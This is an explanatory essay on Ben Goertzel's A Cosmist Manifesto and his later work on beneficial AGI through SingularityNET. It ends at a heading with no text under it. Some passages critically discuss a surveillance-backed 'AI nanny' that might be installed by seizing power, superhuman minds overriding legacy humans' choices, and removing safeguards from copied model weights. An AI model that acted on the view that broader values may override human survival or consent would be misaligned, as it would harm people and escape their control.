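# Ben Goertzel's A Cosmist Manifesto and his spiritual language about AGI

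## What is A Cosmist Manifesto, and what future does it recommend?

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) is a book by the American mathematician and AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It sets out a philosophy of life, which he calls cosmism, for people who expect to live alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves, and perhaps to become such minds. It recommends a future in which humans can choose whether to leave their bodies and brains behind or stay as they are. Much of the difficulty in the book concerns the people who stay, and how firmly Goertzel promises them that choice.

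Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989 and taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia during the 1990s. In his CV, Goertzel (2021) lists a series of AI companies from 1997 onward, the open-source AI project OpenCog, several years as chief scientist of the robot maker Hanson Robotics, and SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services and research that he founded in 2017. He also started the main conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do. He helped spread the term but did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Goertzel recalls that he was preparing a book titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general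 intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the term before them.

In 2010 Goertzel thought that superhuman AGI might come within a few decades, conceivably within one, and almost certainly this century. By September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was saying that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), complained that neither man had given a definition or a test.

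Two other ideas recur throughout the manifesto. The Singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology, driven by AI, changes the world faster than people can follow. Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

### From blog to book

Goertzel traces the book's theme to his childhood, when he read science fiction alongside a life of the Buddha and decided that both went beyond everyday human reality in the same direction. In mid-2009 he set out to write a few pages of notes, spent several 18-hour days at the computer, and posted the results as blog entries. He revised them over the following months using readers' comments. Humanity+ Press, the imprint of a transhumanist organisation on whose board Goertzel sat, published the book in 2010. He deliberately left out references and admits that many of the ideas are not original.

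Goertzel writes that he chose "cosmism" for lack of a better word. He thought "transhumanism", the movement for enhancing human bodies and minds with technology, was too centred on humanity, and many of its followers care most about nearer-term, less radical technologies such as smart drugs and artificial organs. The term also covers too many world-views to be one itself. He found "Singularitarianism" too narrow because it depends on a single hypothetical event, whereas most of what he wants to say would hold even if technology changed minds gradually, without a Singularity. He felt free to adopt "cosmism" because its earlier users held views close to his own. They included his friend the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the Russian cosmists, thinkers from the nineteenth-century philosopher Nikolai Fedorov onward who saw conquering death and settling space as humanity's task.

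Goertzel defines Cosmism as a practical philosophy for "exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos". A practical philosophy, in his sense, is a world-view and set of values that give concrete guidance in life. A cosmist pursues joy, growth and freedom for all beings, keeps trying to understand the universe from many perspectives, and is open to revising any belief or habit.

Goertzel says that nobody can prove a world-view like cosmism by science or mathematics; a person or group adopts it or does not. He argues for adopting it because he thinks the world-views most people now hold will guide them badly through the changes ahead. He does not expect cosmism to last forever. He thinks sufficiently advanced minds may find it about as silly as every other philosophy of "legacy humans", his term for people who keep the present human body and mind, and he doubts that this will sadden him.

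### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

Near the front of the book stands a list of ten convictions. The futurist writer Giulio Prisco drafted it for the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended it. In shortened form:

1. Humans will merge with technology ever faster. Some will remain human, with far more options, and others will grow into new kinds of intelligence.
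2. We will develop sentient AI and mind uploading. Uploaded people can live indefinitely, and some will merge with each other and with AIs.
3. We will spread to the stars, and meet and merge with other species there.
4. We will build virtual worlds that sentient minds can live in, until the line between physical and synthetic reality disappears.
5. We will learn to engineer space and time, a "future magic" beyond present imagination.
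6. Science will deliver most of what religions promise, including, eventually, the resurrection of the dead.
7. Intelligent beings will come to shape how the cosmos develops more than anything else does, and will guide it along a course they have chosen.
8. Technology will drastically reduce scarcity, and new forms of self-regulation will keep the creation of minds from exhausting the available resources.
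9. New ethical systems will emerge, based on spreading joy, growth and freedom and on principles nobody can yet imagine.
10. All this will give humans and their successors experiences far deeper than legacy humans can have.

Prisco added a note to keep readers from taking these items as forecasts, which would make them extremely confident. He explained that "will" expresses an intention, not something inevitable. "We want to do this, we are confident that we can do it," he wrote, and promised to try his best. This explanation fits some items better than others. A group can decide to work on mind uploading, but it can't decide whether there are other species among the stars to merge with or whether the whole adventure will feel wonderful. Prisco's confidence that they can do it is also a prediction.

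Goertzel thought the ten points would be almost obvious to anyone with the right mindset, and the first readers mostly agreed with them. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, disagreed with nothing in the finished book. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, considered each conviction in turn and accepted most of them, but he objected to the promise of abundance. Cannon expects new scarcities to replace the old ones, and he wants people to prepare for the horrible prophecies as well as the happy ones. The list offers little help with the horrible ones. Its only explicit hazard is that the creation of minds might get out of control, and Goertzel adds in the same sentence that new systems will emerge to deal with it.

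### Joy, growth and choice

The convictions describe the future cosmists want. To judge whether a given action or future is good, Goertzel uses three values, which he defines fairly precisely. He models the world as a web of patterns, where a pattern is anything that represents a complicated collection of things more simply. Growth, one of the three values, is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. It requires some continuity, so a mind that vanishes and is replaced by another has not grown.

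Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, an idea he takes from the psychologist Paulhan, who a century earlier had called happiness the feeling of increasing order. A mind looks for certain patterns in its experience and feels joy when they appear. On this account, crack cocaine produces joy, but a poor sort, because the feeling of unity comes from putting much of the mind to sleep. Joy also depends on unity increasing, so a pleasant world that never changes cannot stay joyful. Goertzel notes that lottery winners are ecstatic for a while but in the long run no happier than other people.

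Choice is the most complicated of the three values and the only one that requires individual minds. Goertzel writes that joy and growth could exist in a cosmos with no individuals. Valuing choice means valuing beings that make decisions, even if they are wrong to imagine that their free will is all-powerful.

Goertzel had already combined joy, growth and choice before the book, as "Voluntary Joyous Growth" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). In a blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011), he tried to explain why he singled out these three values. Growth turns present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. Choice turns future possibility into present actuality, since only some of the plants the seed might have become ever exist. He offers no such formula for joy, writing that "Joy just is." The new definition of choice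 weakens it as a value. If the meeting of seed and soil already counts as choosing, then choice no longer picks out persons, and its link to persons was what made it useful for protecting anyone.

When values conflict, Goertzel advises cosmists to "obsolete the dilemma", that is, to change the technology or the point of view until the conflict no longer arises. Meat grown in a laboratory would end the argument over killing animals for food. A safe way to remove an embryo early and incubate it elsewhere would largely end the one over abortion. He concedes that this does not tell anyone where to draw the line in the meantime. He also admits that he does not send even a tenth of his income to starving children and feels some guilt about it, and he looks to a future without scarcity to remove the dilemma.

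### Uploads and superhuman minds

Based on those values, Goertzel recommends the two most radical technologies in the convictions, uploading and superhuman AGI. He argues that an uploaded Bob Jones would be the same mind as the original in the same sense that Bob Jones at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob Jones at 4:14, because the patterns that make up the mind are all still there. For people who worry about a break in the self, he suggests replacing the brain with a digital simulation one neuron at a time. He is less sure that a human mind would stay human inside a desktop computer, because so much of the mind comes from the body, and he thinks uploads might need something like a body to remain themselves. He would not make any of this compulsory, and he considers imposing immortality on people who do not want it nearly as bad as imposing death on people who do not want to die.

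Goertzel argues that superhuman AGI is worth building for the sake of the new minds themselves, though he grants that simpler, narrow AI would probably serve people fairly well. He thinks helping these minds come into existence has value, just as helping other humans does, and that they will experience more joy and growth than any human can. He expects the vast majority of people, given the option, to choose to become such minds. He says growth always carries risk, and the chapter ends with "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!", on the condition that the builders design it with proper values in mind.

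### Building quickly in a divided world

Goertzel argues that the most ethical course is to press ahead quickly with beneficial uses of powerful technologies before someone else develops the destructive ones. Many parties are working on these technologies without coordination, a good number of them want military dominance, and they will not stop if well-meaning developers hold back. In a peaceful, well-organised world where a benevolent central committee decided which technologies to explore and how fast, he writes, humanity should almost surely manage dangerous technology very differently.

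Goertzel calls this argument strong but not unassailable, and that seems right. It works only if well-meaning researchers can predict which advances will be beneficial and can keep their results from the people they are racing. He himself says that nobody can yet rationally assess the danger of technologies that do not exist. That is as much a reason to doubt the case for speed as the case for delay.

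Goertzel then raises the possibility that humans are too ethically unreliable to handle the technology they are inventing, and will soon need benevolent AGIs to manage it for them. He asks, "Do we need an AI babysitter?" and leaves the question open in the manifesto.

A year later Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, came down, "gradually and reluctantly", on the side of yes. The machine he describes would stand about as far above humans in intelligence as humans stand above apes. It would command a worldwide surveillance network and a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, scarcity and involuntary death, blocking technologies that threatened its mission, and handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He rests the proposal on five premises:

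- Nobody can halt technological progress.
- Progress lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage.
- Humans will become less and less able to keep watch over it all.
- A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity.
- A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

Most of the dispute is over whether a nanny would be easier to build. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems that stand in the way of a fully trustworthy superintelligence. Goertzel replies to similar complaints that the nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while rewriting its own mind, which he considers the hard part. But he admits that nobody can specify its goals precisely. As a safeguard, he would giveit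 a further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread the others. He grants that it might misread that goal too, which is a serious problem for a machine with a robot army.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the value he places on choice. The nanny would avoid acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose, but this would not protect dissenters. Goertzel thinks it could conceivably be installed through cooperation among the great powers, or by one party seizing power without asking permission. He says that a large part of his personality rebels against the idea, and he compares the nanny to government, as something offensive but necessary.

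### Does cosmism advocate human extinction?

Goertzel devotes a chapter of the manifesto to this question. He concedes that joy, growth and choice could all exist without humans, but he rejects the forcible abolition of humanity as "a rather strong violation of the value of choice". Cosmism encourages people to choose to transform themselves into something more joyful, but nobody may force the change on those who decline. Those who decline, in turn, may not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. Goertzel expects that some balancing will always be necessary, since the universe may not allow all three values to reach their maximum together.

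Goertzel then poses a deliberately stark choice between a static, depressing, fascist world that humans dominate and a joyful, growing, free world with no humans in it. He says the cosmist answer is obviously the world without humans. In his view, people have value as sentient beings and as complex systems of patterns, but they are not uniquely important. He writes that if humanity's survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win."

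He thinks the case is extremely unlikely to arise, mainly because humans will be too weak compared with the minds they create to obstruct anyone's joy or growth. Asked whether he would stop his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he replied that a path to AGI that required such destruction was probably a poor one, and that a better one could be found. He does not say what he would do if nobody found it. He also says that any guarantee of human welfare after a Singularity will be "bloody hard to come by".

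On a generous reading, the protection of choice still holds despite the statement that broader values would win. The dilemma compares two finished worlds and leaves open how anyone gets from one to the other, so a person can prefer the free world without humans and still refuse to kill anybody to bring it about. The fascist world also allows little choice, so choice is one of the values that count against it.

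The problem arises in a less extreme case, where a human society is slow and modestly happy, rather than fascist or miserable, but occupies resources that transhuman minds could turn into vastly more joy and growth. Goertzel wants choice for all beings, but he never ranks it above joy and growth, and he gives no person a veto. The wish of legacy humans to carry on is therefore one consideration among very many. The word "violently" suggests that he would not let a small net gain override that wish, but he names no threshold.

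In April 2010, a reader of the blog entry *What Is Cosmism?* asked whether the manifesto would oppose a mass killing if machine minds of equal number and quality replaced the victims. By Goertzel's definitions it should, because the killing would override the victims' choice and because people who are destroyed and replaced have not grown. But he does not treat continuity as absolute, and he allows that some old patterns "may need to cede to the new".

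Goertzel's reason for calling the conflict unlikely is also a reason for concern. If humans are too weak to get in the way, stronger minds have little motive to remove them, but humans are also unable to defend their choice, which then depends entirely on those minds continuing to respect it. A superhuman cosmist could abandon that respect, since a cosmist takes nothing as axiomatic and the convictions include an expectation of ethical principles that no one can yet imagine. The closest thing to a guarantee that Goertzel thinks feasible is a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to grow beyond the human condition gradually. For those who want to remain legacy humans, he holds a strong presumption against force and, in the 2011 essay, wishes for them to be able to stay as they are.

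## How does Goertzel join spiritual ideas to science, and does he call the result a religion?

Goertzel believes that everything in the universe has some awareness, that the universe as a whole probably does too, and that people will be able to build gods. He insists that cosmism is not a religion. He reconciles these views by arguing that science depends on assumptions nobody can prove, so people who value science need a philosophy that works well with it.

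### An aware universe

The manifesto sets out 27 principles, which Goertzel expects to divide readers more than the ten convictions did. He writes that perhaps nobody but himself will ever accept them all. The first is panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness. He explains it with three categories from the American philosopher Charles Peirce: a First is pure being, before anyone analyses it; a Second is the raw impact of one thing on another; and a Third is a relationship, such as a pattern. Goertzel treats raw awareness as a First, which a rock has just as a person does. The two differ enormously as Thirds, because a person contains far more complex networks of patterns. He sees reflective human consciousness as the form awareness takes in one part of a complicated brain.

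He supports this by saying that most early cultures and most Buddhist meditators found it obvious, and that every other view of awareness runs into contradictions. The first point is weak evidence, since early cultures found many false things obvious. The second leaves out a well-known difficulty for panpsychism, the combination problem, which is how to explain countless tiny awarenesses adding up to the single awareness of one person. Goertzel writes that the awareness of different parts of the brain can be more or less closely "coupled", but he doesn't explain how coupling turns many experiences into one. The claim is philosophical, since no known experiment could show that a rock has no awareness at all.

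In *Some Cosmist Principles* (January 2010), Goertzel presented the universal mind as a result of panpsychism. In the book he dropped the words "as a result" and wrote only that the universe as a whole quite likely has a form of awareness, in some meaningful sense. This was a sensible retreat, because a whole need not be aware just because its parts are. A stadium full of conscious people, for example, is not obviously conscious itself. He admits that "the universe as a whole" is an unclear concept, and he compares humans trying to understand its awareness to bacteria living in a human body. People who feel in touch with it during meditation can't tell whether they have reached the whole or only some region much larger than themselves. When he asks whether he has reconstructed God, he calls it a trick question, because "God" means so many things.

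Goertzel is more modest about his web of patterns, which he calls one often-useful way to model the world. He grants that what counts as a pattern depends on the mind observing it. He also says that patterns continue much more than they would in a random universe, which Peirce called the tendency to take habits. Everyday experience supports this for the past, but whether it will hold in the future is a problem he returns to in his account of science.

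### Compassion and evil

Goertzel calls compassion a critical principle of the universe and derives it from the tendency to take habits. Suppose Jim has lost his wife and Bob feels for him. The pattern of losing one's wife then exists in both men, and when the two copies interact, unity increases, which Goertzel defines as joy. A compassionate mind lets this happen. Compassion can go too far, as with Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who goes mad from feeling for too many people with conflicting needs. If every mind opened completely to every other, Goertzel expects a huge burst of joy, but he wonders whether anything would be left to unite.

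The derivation doesn't work as it stands. Patterns may persist through time without feelings passing from one mind to another, and where feelings do pass, panic and hatred spread as well as love. The universe's tendency to form habits gives no evident reason to expect kind ones. Goertzel's later claim that superintelligence tends toward compassion therefore needs better support. He also says that feeling and showing compassion keeps a mind healthy and balanced. Psychologists could test that, and it could be true even if the cosmic principle were false.

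Goertzel presents his account of evil as speculation, "going way out on a metaphysical limb", and calls part of it intuition. The traditional problem is why an all-powerful and merciful God would allow torture and starvation, and the traditional answer is that God could not remove suffering without removing free will. Goertzel doesn't believe in that sort of free will, or in devils, but he keeps the idea of a trade-off. He suggests that pain comes from signals that warn an organism of threats to its existence as a separate thing, so a universe with separate things in it will contain pain. In his account, joy needs separation too, because things must be apart before they can come together. He concludes that "separation exists to enable love".

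This might explain why there is some pain, but not why there is so much. A child can enjoy coming home without first having had cancer. Elsewhere in the book, Goertzel describes people with neurological disorders who recognise a sensation as pain but do not mind it. Their bodies still register the damage, so a person can get the warning without suffering, and separateness does not seem to require the suffering. The conclusion also gives separation a purpose. That is natural for someone who believes in a creator, but harder to justify if nobody designed the universe.

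### Psi

One of Goertzel's unusual beliefs, that psi is probably real, can be tested by ordinary experiment. Psi means alleged mental powers such as telepathy, seeing the future and moving objects by thought. He put the odds at about even until he read Damien Broderick's *Outside the Gates of Science* and some of the research it cites, and then moved to "90-10 in favor". He expects a scientific model of psi within half a century. He takes psi as a sign that distant parts of the universe are closely connected, and suggests it could reflect the workings of the universal mind.

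Most scientists do not accept that psi exists. The year after the manifesto appeared, the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in which students seemed to respond to events that had not yet happened. Other psychologists repeated the experiments with larger samples and found no effect. Goertzel himself grants that current theories offer no clear mechanism and that many supposed psychics were frauds. Given all this, 90 per cent confidence is far too high.

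Goertzel would count the existence of psi as evidence for a universal mind, but disproving psi would do little to weaken his view, because he says only that the two may be linked. He is more cautious about the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's "morphogenetic fields", through which similar living things would supposedly share patterns at a distance. He calls them a real scientific possibility but says they lack the dramatic evidence he sees for psi.

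### Science and acts of faith

To connect these ideas to science, Goertzel starts with the philosopher David Hume. Goertzel writes that all the observations scientists accept would fit in one large but finite computer file. To predict anything beyond the file, scientists must assume something that is not in it. For example, past sunrises alone, however many, cannot justify the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Scientists commonly prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor, but this requires some prior sense of what is simple. Goertzel calls such assumptions "acts of faith".

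Goertzel sees religion as one way people organise their acts of faith. He thinks it suits scientists poorly because it is so detached from their work. He recommends a "science-friendly philosophy", one that helps a person do science better and is itself enriched by doing science. He offers cosmism as an example. Since proof can't settle the choice, it comes down to intuition or a taste for elegance and harmony.

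The argument starts from a sound premise, that scientists rely on something they cannot prove. Hume's problem of induction has no generally accepted solution. But the argument uses "faith" both for this reliance and for belief in a universal mind, which are very different. Nobody could live without trusting, for example, that food will nourish them today as it did yesterday, whereas belief in a universal mind is optional. Scientists' need for the first kind of trust gives them no reason to believe in a universal mind.

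Goertzel gives no evidence that cosmists do better science than other people, though his first condition also sounds like something one could check. His one detailed example suggests otherwise. He describes a friend, an innovative physical scientist and Orthodox Jew, who compartmentalises his faith and avoids analysing it on principle. Goertzel finds this bizarre and thinks it wastes possible connections between ideas. But he reports that the friend's sense of simplicity in scientific work was about the same as any other scientist's, and he names no discovery that the friend missed.

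A plainer philosophy would pass the test just as well. A researcher could assume that patterns tend to continue, prefer simple explanations and stay ready to change their mind, without any view on whether rocks are conscious. In most laboratories a panpsychist and a sceptic would run the same experiment. The study of consciousness may be an exception, because a panpsychist might well ask different questions there. Goertzel mentions the biologist Francisco Varela and the physicist David Bohm, who wanted a discipline that would combine first-person experience with scientific data. The argument usefully shows that cosmism is compatible with science, but it doesn't support the cosmist picture of the universe.

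### Building gods, and believing it will work

Goertzel takes his idea of a god from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suggested that humanity's role may be "not to worship God - but to create Him". Goertzel drops the Christian wording and the assumption that a species has an assigned role, but keeps the project of engineering a "superhumanly intelligent, powerful and benevolent entity", perhaps a digital or quantum computer. This god would be part of nature, and he doesn't ask anyone to worship it. It could solve human problems, speed up joy, growth and choice, and invite people into its mind. He thinks people might also become gods, though he asks how fast a human mind could grow and still be the same person.

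He says that nobody can know what such a god would do, any more than a cockroach can predict a war or an election. That fits awkwardly with calling it benevolent. People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing a single move, but this depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. To expect good results from a god, its builders would need similar knowledge of its aims, and Goertzel doesn't say how they would get it. He says people need to study the question much more before they know whether and when to build one. He advises against rushing, and asks for serious resources and enthusiasm to explore the possibility.

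Enthusiasm is a deliberate part of Goertzel's programme. He thinks traditional religions are good at getting people to believe they will succeed, and he wants cosmists to learn from them. In support, he cites the placebo effect and a finding that people solve mathematics problems better after reading about a mathematician who shares their birthday. In 2007 he gave a lecture to the World Transhumanist Association called "A Positive Singularity in Ten Years - If We Really, Really Try". He still held this view in 2010, when he wrote that if a significant part of humanity passionately wanted a good Singularity within ten years, it would very probably happen.

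The ten years from the lecture ended in 2017 without a Singularity, but most of humanity never tried to bring one about, so his claim has never really been tested. His main evidence is the Manhattan Project, which he thinks produced atomic bombs so quickly because its scientists were extremely motivated. But they also had vast resources and knew before they started that uranium atoms could split, whereas Goertzel says in the same book that nobody yet knows the best path to AGI. By his own account, the scientists were also motivated by fear of a horrible enemy rather than by positive thinking.

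His advice to individuals is more careful. He says great athletes reason coolly when they choose an approach and believe wholeheartedly when they carry it out. He likewise wants cosmists to estimate risks without letting hope bias them, and to save positive belief for intuition and creative work. By that rule, they should reason coolly about whether to build a god.

### "Cosmism is not a religion"

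Goertzel writes that "Cosmism is not a religion", but that it could provide some of religion's benefits in a way that fits better with science. He credits religion with providing practical guidance, hope, a feeling of connection to something beyond the self, and a strong sense of community, but blames it for wars and for suppressing joy, growth, choice and knowledge. He thinks science has not disproved the traditional religions but is displacing them decade by decade, and that most of their doctrines would look insane if only one person held them. He therefore proposes cosmism as a possible "post-religion" that fills some of religion's roles without its superstitions.

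Goertzel's father, who often attends Unitarian services, pointed out that Unitarianism and cosmism had much in common. Unitarian Universalism grew out of Christianity but does not require its members to believe in God. Its principles include the worth of every person, a free search for truth, and respect for the web of existence to which people belong. Goertzel finds nothing in Unitarianism that conflicts with cosmism, though he sees a lack of interest there in growing beyond present humanity. He writes that Unitarianism plus transhumanism is a close approximation of cosmism, though he thinks the combination yields ideas that neither has alone.

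Goertzel writes, "There will never be a Cosmist Church of any size or influence." He thinks that rigid doctrines fit well-organised groups best, which is how Catholicism outlasted the looser Gnostic sects of early Christianity, and that cosmism is too flexible for such a group. He would welcome a loose confederation, either new or inside an existing futurist group, that accepted it might soon become obsolete. He imagines its services as a mix of the Burning Man festival, with fewer drugs, and a futurist conference, with fewer speeches. He admits they would lack the sense of purpose of a religious gathering, and thinks that helping members achieve great things might appeal to more people.

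A reader of the blog draft *Cosmism as Old-Style Philosophy* thought Goertzel dismissed religion too quickly. The reader objected that religions have long asked what kind of beings people must become to hold godlike power without turning into demons. The complaint is fair, since the book proposes building gods.

### How others see it

Prisco, the futurist who drafted the ten convictions, is happier with religious language than Goertzel is. In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* (2015), he calls the manifesto "the Bible of modern Cosmism". He stresses continuity with traditional religions and hopes that cosmism will give future generations what religion gave their grandparents, including the hope of meeting dead loved ones again. He also quotes a much less fervent definition that Goertzel wrote with two co-authors. It describes cosmism as a laid-back version of transhumanism in which it doesn't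 matter whether people think the universe consists of information or "God stuff".

The cosmist convictions mostly fit the religion that Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, already had. Mormon tradition describes humans as gods in embryo, and he expects technology to fulfil prophecies such as the resurrection. He and Goertzel differ most over timing. Cannon argues that other civilisations have probably become godlike before ours, so evolution already takes place within someone's intentions, while Goertzel leaves open whether any superhuman minds exist yet. Cannon can accept so much of cosmism without leaving his church, which suggests that cosmism does not function as a rival faith.

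Some critics compare transhumanism to a cult. Dale Carrico, a critic of the movement, calls its followers "Robot Cultists". Abbott, in *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (2012), thought the term perhaps unduly insulting but nearly accurate for people like Prisco who embrace cosmism as a religion, and he worried about rich people who literally worship progress. A writer in The New Atlantis judged the cult comparison mostly wrong. It fits Goertzel's book badly, because he tells readers that he may disagree with his own teaching within a month, which cult founders do not usually do.

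The best-known recent criticism places cosmism in a larger group called TESCREAL. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. Globaia's summary of the paper links the "C" to Goertzel, the manifesto and SingularityNET. Torres has also called the whole bundle "a new, secular religion" whose followers mean to build heaven themselves.

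Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, replied that atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. Brennan also objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Both points are good, but they defend effective altruists better than they defend Goertzel. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism, an earlier movement for settling space and creating posthuman minds. That leaves out panpsychism and the universal mind, which Goertzel says set cosmism apart from ordinary transhumanism. Goertzel rejects forcing change on anyone, unlike the governments that sterilised people in the name of eugenics. But the comparison with eugenics is harder to dismiss when he ranks kinds of minds by how much joy and growth they are capable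 of.

Scholars of religion have found older patterns in futurism in general, though none of the works here is a study of the manifesto. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces belief in uploading and transcendent machines to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Zimmerman wrote *The Singularity* (2008) before the manifesto appeared and does not mention Goertzel. He traces the Christian idea that humans can become godlike from St Paul and Luther through the philosopher Hegel to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hegel thought that God becomes fully real only through human history, and Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up.

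Goertzel's gods fit this pattern well, but his universal mind doesn't. Kurzweil thinks the universe has yet to wake up, while Goertzel thinks everything has always been aware, an idea he associates with Buddhist meditation and early cultures. Even where an idea's ancestry is clear, that is little reason to accept or reject it, just as astronomy isn't discredited by having developed alongside astrology.

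The anthropologist Beth Singler, interviewed by Louis Brickell for *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, suggests that AI enthusiasts avoid the word "religion" partly because its practices, such as prayers and icons, make them uneasy. She was also speaking about AI in general, not Goertzel. He is less uneasy than most about such practices, since he is willing to plan a service, but he too doubts that the label "Church" would help.

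### Two definitions of religion

Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by religion. One common definition requires belief in supernatural beings or powers. By that definition, most of cosmism is not religious, because its gods are machines, its resurrection is done by engineering, and Goertzel expects science to explain psi. The universal mind is harder to classify. It is not supernatural if it is only a kind of awareness that belongs to nature, as gravity does, but it starts to resemble the God of some mystics if it acts in the world through psi and people can commune with it. Goertzel says too little about it to decide, so cosmism is probably not a religion by this definition, though the universal mind leaves some doubt.

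Religion can also be defined by what it does for people. Cosmism offers several of the benefits Goertzel himself attributes to religion, including guidance through its three values, hope through the prospect of defeating death, and connection through the universal mind. A reader who lives by the book could get from it much of what others get from a faith. Cosmism has done far less to create a community, although by 2015 an organiser named Vlad Bowen had set up a Cosmism Foundation and held a conference. By this definition, cosmism can be a religion for an individual but is hardly one for a society. The definition is also very broad, and would include many political movements.

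## What has Goertzel said about benevolent superintelligence through SingularityNET?

Goertzel thinks a superintelligence will probably treat people well if its builders give it compassionate goals, let it grow up doing useful work, and keep any one company or government from controlling it. SingularityNET is his attempt to spread that control. SingularityNET described itself as "a decentralized, open market and inter-network for AIs" in the title of its 2017 white paper, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020) cites. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so it needs no central owner. Goertzel makes the detailed case for benevolence in his personal newsletter, Eurykosmotron, and in interviews, speaking for himself rather than the company.

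### The AI Buddha

In 2004, six years before the manifesto, Goertzel saw two strong options for humanity. An "AI Big Brother" would rule people and keep the peace, much like the AI nanny he proposed later. An "AI Buddha" would follow the principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth and repeatedly improve itself until it was vastly superintelligent. He tentatively preferred the Buddha but wanted much more research on primitive AIs first.

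He built the principle up in steps. A machine that only maximised happiness might turn the universe into one endless wave of pleasure with no minds left in it. Adding growth rules this out, because growth requires the universe to keep producing new patterns. But Goertzel thought a universe guided only by joy and growth would probably not keep humans, because they are far from maximally happy, so he added choice. When two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more joy and growth overall. He considered a version that put choice first and used joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but liked it less, because everyone might choose to sit alone playing video games forever. Under either version, a person whose wishes conflict with a superintelligence's would usually lose, since the superintelligence can create more joy and growth.

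Goertzel left compassion off his list of values because he expected it to follow from the others, since being good to people is generally an effective way to get them to contribute to joy and growth. He called a modest level of compassion a "universal attractor", a pattern that tends to arise in many different systems from many starting points. He thought the absolute compassion of a Buddha or a Mother Teresa was less likely to be one.

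### The campaign for beneficial AGI

In November 2023 Goertzel published *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto* in his newsletter, announcing that he was working to bring about beneficial general intelligence (BGI) "sooner rather than later" and that his readers probably should be too. The first BGI summit opened in Panama City on 27 February 2024. Goertzel said there that an early prototype framework for AGI could be operating the following year, according to a news report that BillK (2024) passed on to a futurist mailing list in *‘Baby AGI’ could be a reality in early 2025*. A second conference followed in Istanbul in autumn 2025.

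In 2024 SingularityNET offered more than $1 million in grants to developers of beneficial AGI, TechRadar reported. In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues propose an eventual global constitution for benevolent AGI, which they call "a living compass".

His own technical work centres on Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve. By contrast, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text. By 2026 Hyperon's basic infrastructure worked, and his team was moving a couple of decades' worth of AGI prototypes onto it.

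### Why spread the ownership?

Goertzel told TechRadar that a single party in control of AGI would direct the AGI's mind towards that party's narrow interests. He would rather see AGI develop like the internet or the free operating system Linux, "by and for everyone and no one". He believes that an AGI is much less likely to end up with a narrow, destructive goal if thousands or millions of different people help build and govern it. He adds that open-source software is often safer than closed software for similar reasons.

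In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel acknowledged that decentralisation isn't automatically safe, since it can put a dangerous technology into dangerous hands. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can download the model and train away its safeguards. He thinks a network can avoid this if much of its intelligence lies in knowledge that its members keep updating together. A thief could copy the code but would lose access to those updates and fall behind.

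Goertzel acknowledges several ways this might fail. Terrorists with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network might still make a bioweapon, and even a fast response can't take back a pathogen once it has been released. A state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. Where votes depend on holdings of a digital currency, a few "whales" with very large holdings could capture the network's government, and he says he and his colleagues don't yet have a proven way to prevent this.

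Goertzel says Hyperon will not need giant data centres because it can run across ordinary computers. But the cheaper an AGI is to run, the easier it is for a small group to run its own, so the plan works only if the network has a very large lead over any breakaway copy. Nobody can measure that lead until an AGI is running on such a network.

Goertzel also argues that a decentralised network would pursue a blend of its participants' goals, which he considers closer to human welfare than profit or national power. But that blend depends on who participates. Goertzel worries that people in countries such as the Central African Republic will lose their livelihoods to AI and have no basic income, and these people are also among the least likely to have a say in a blockchain network.

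### How to raise a machine

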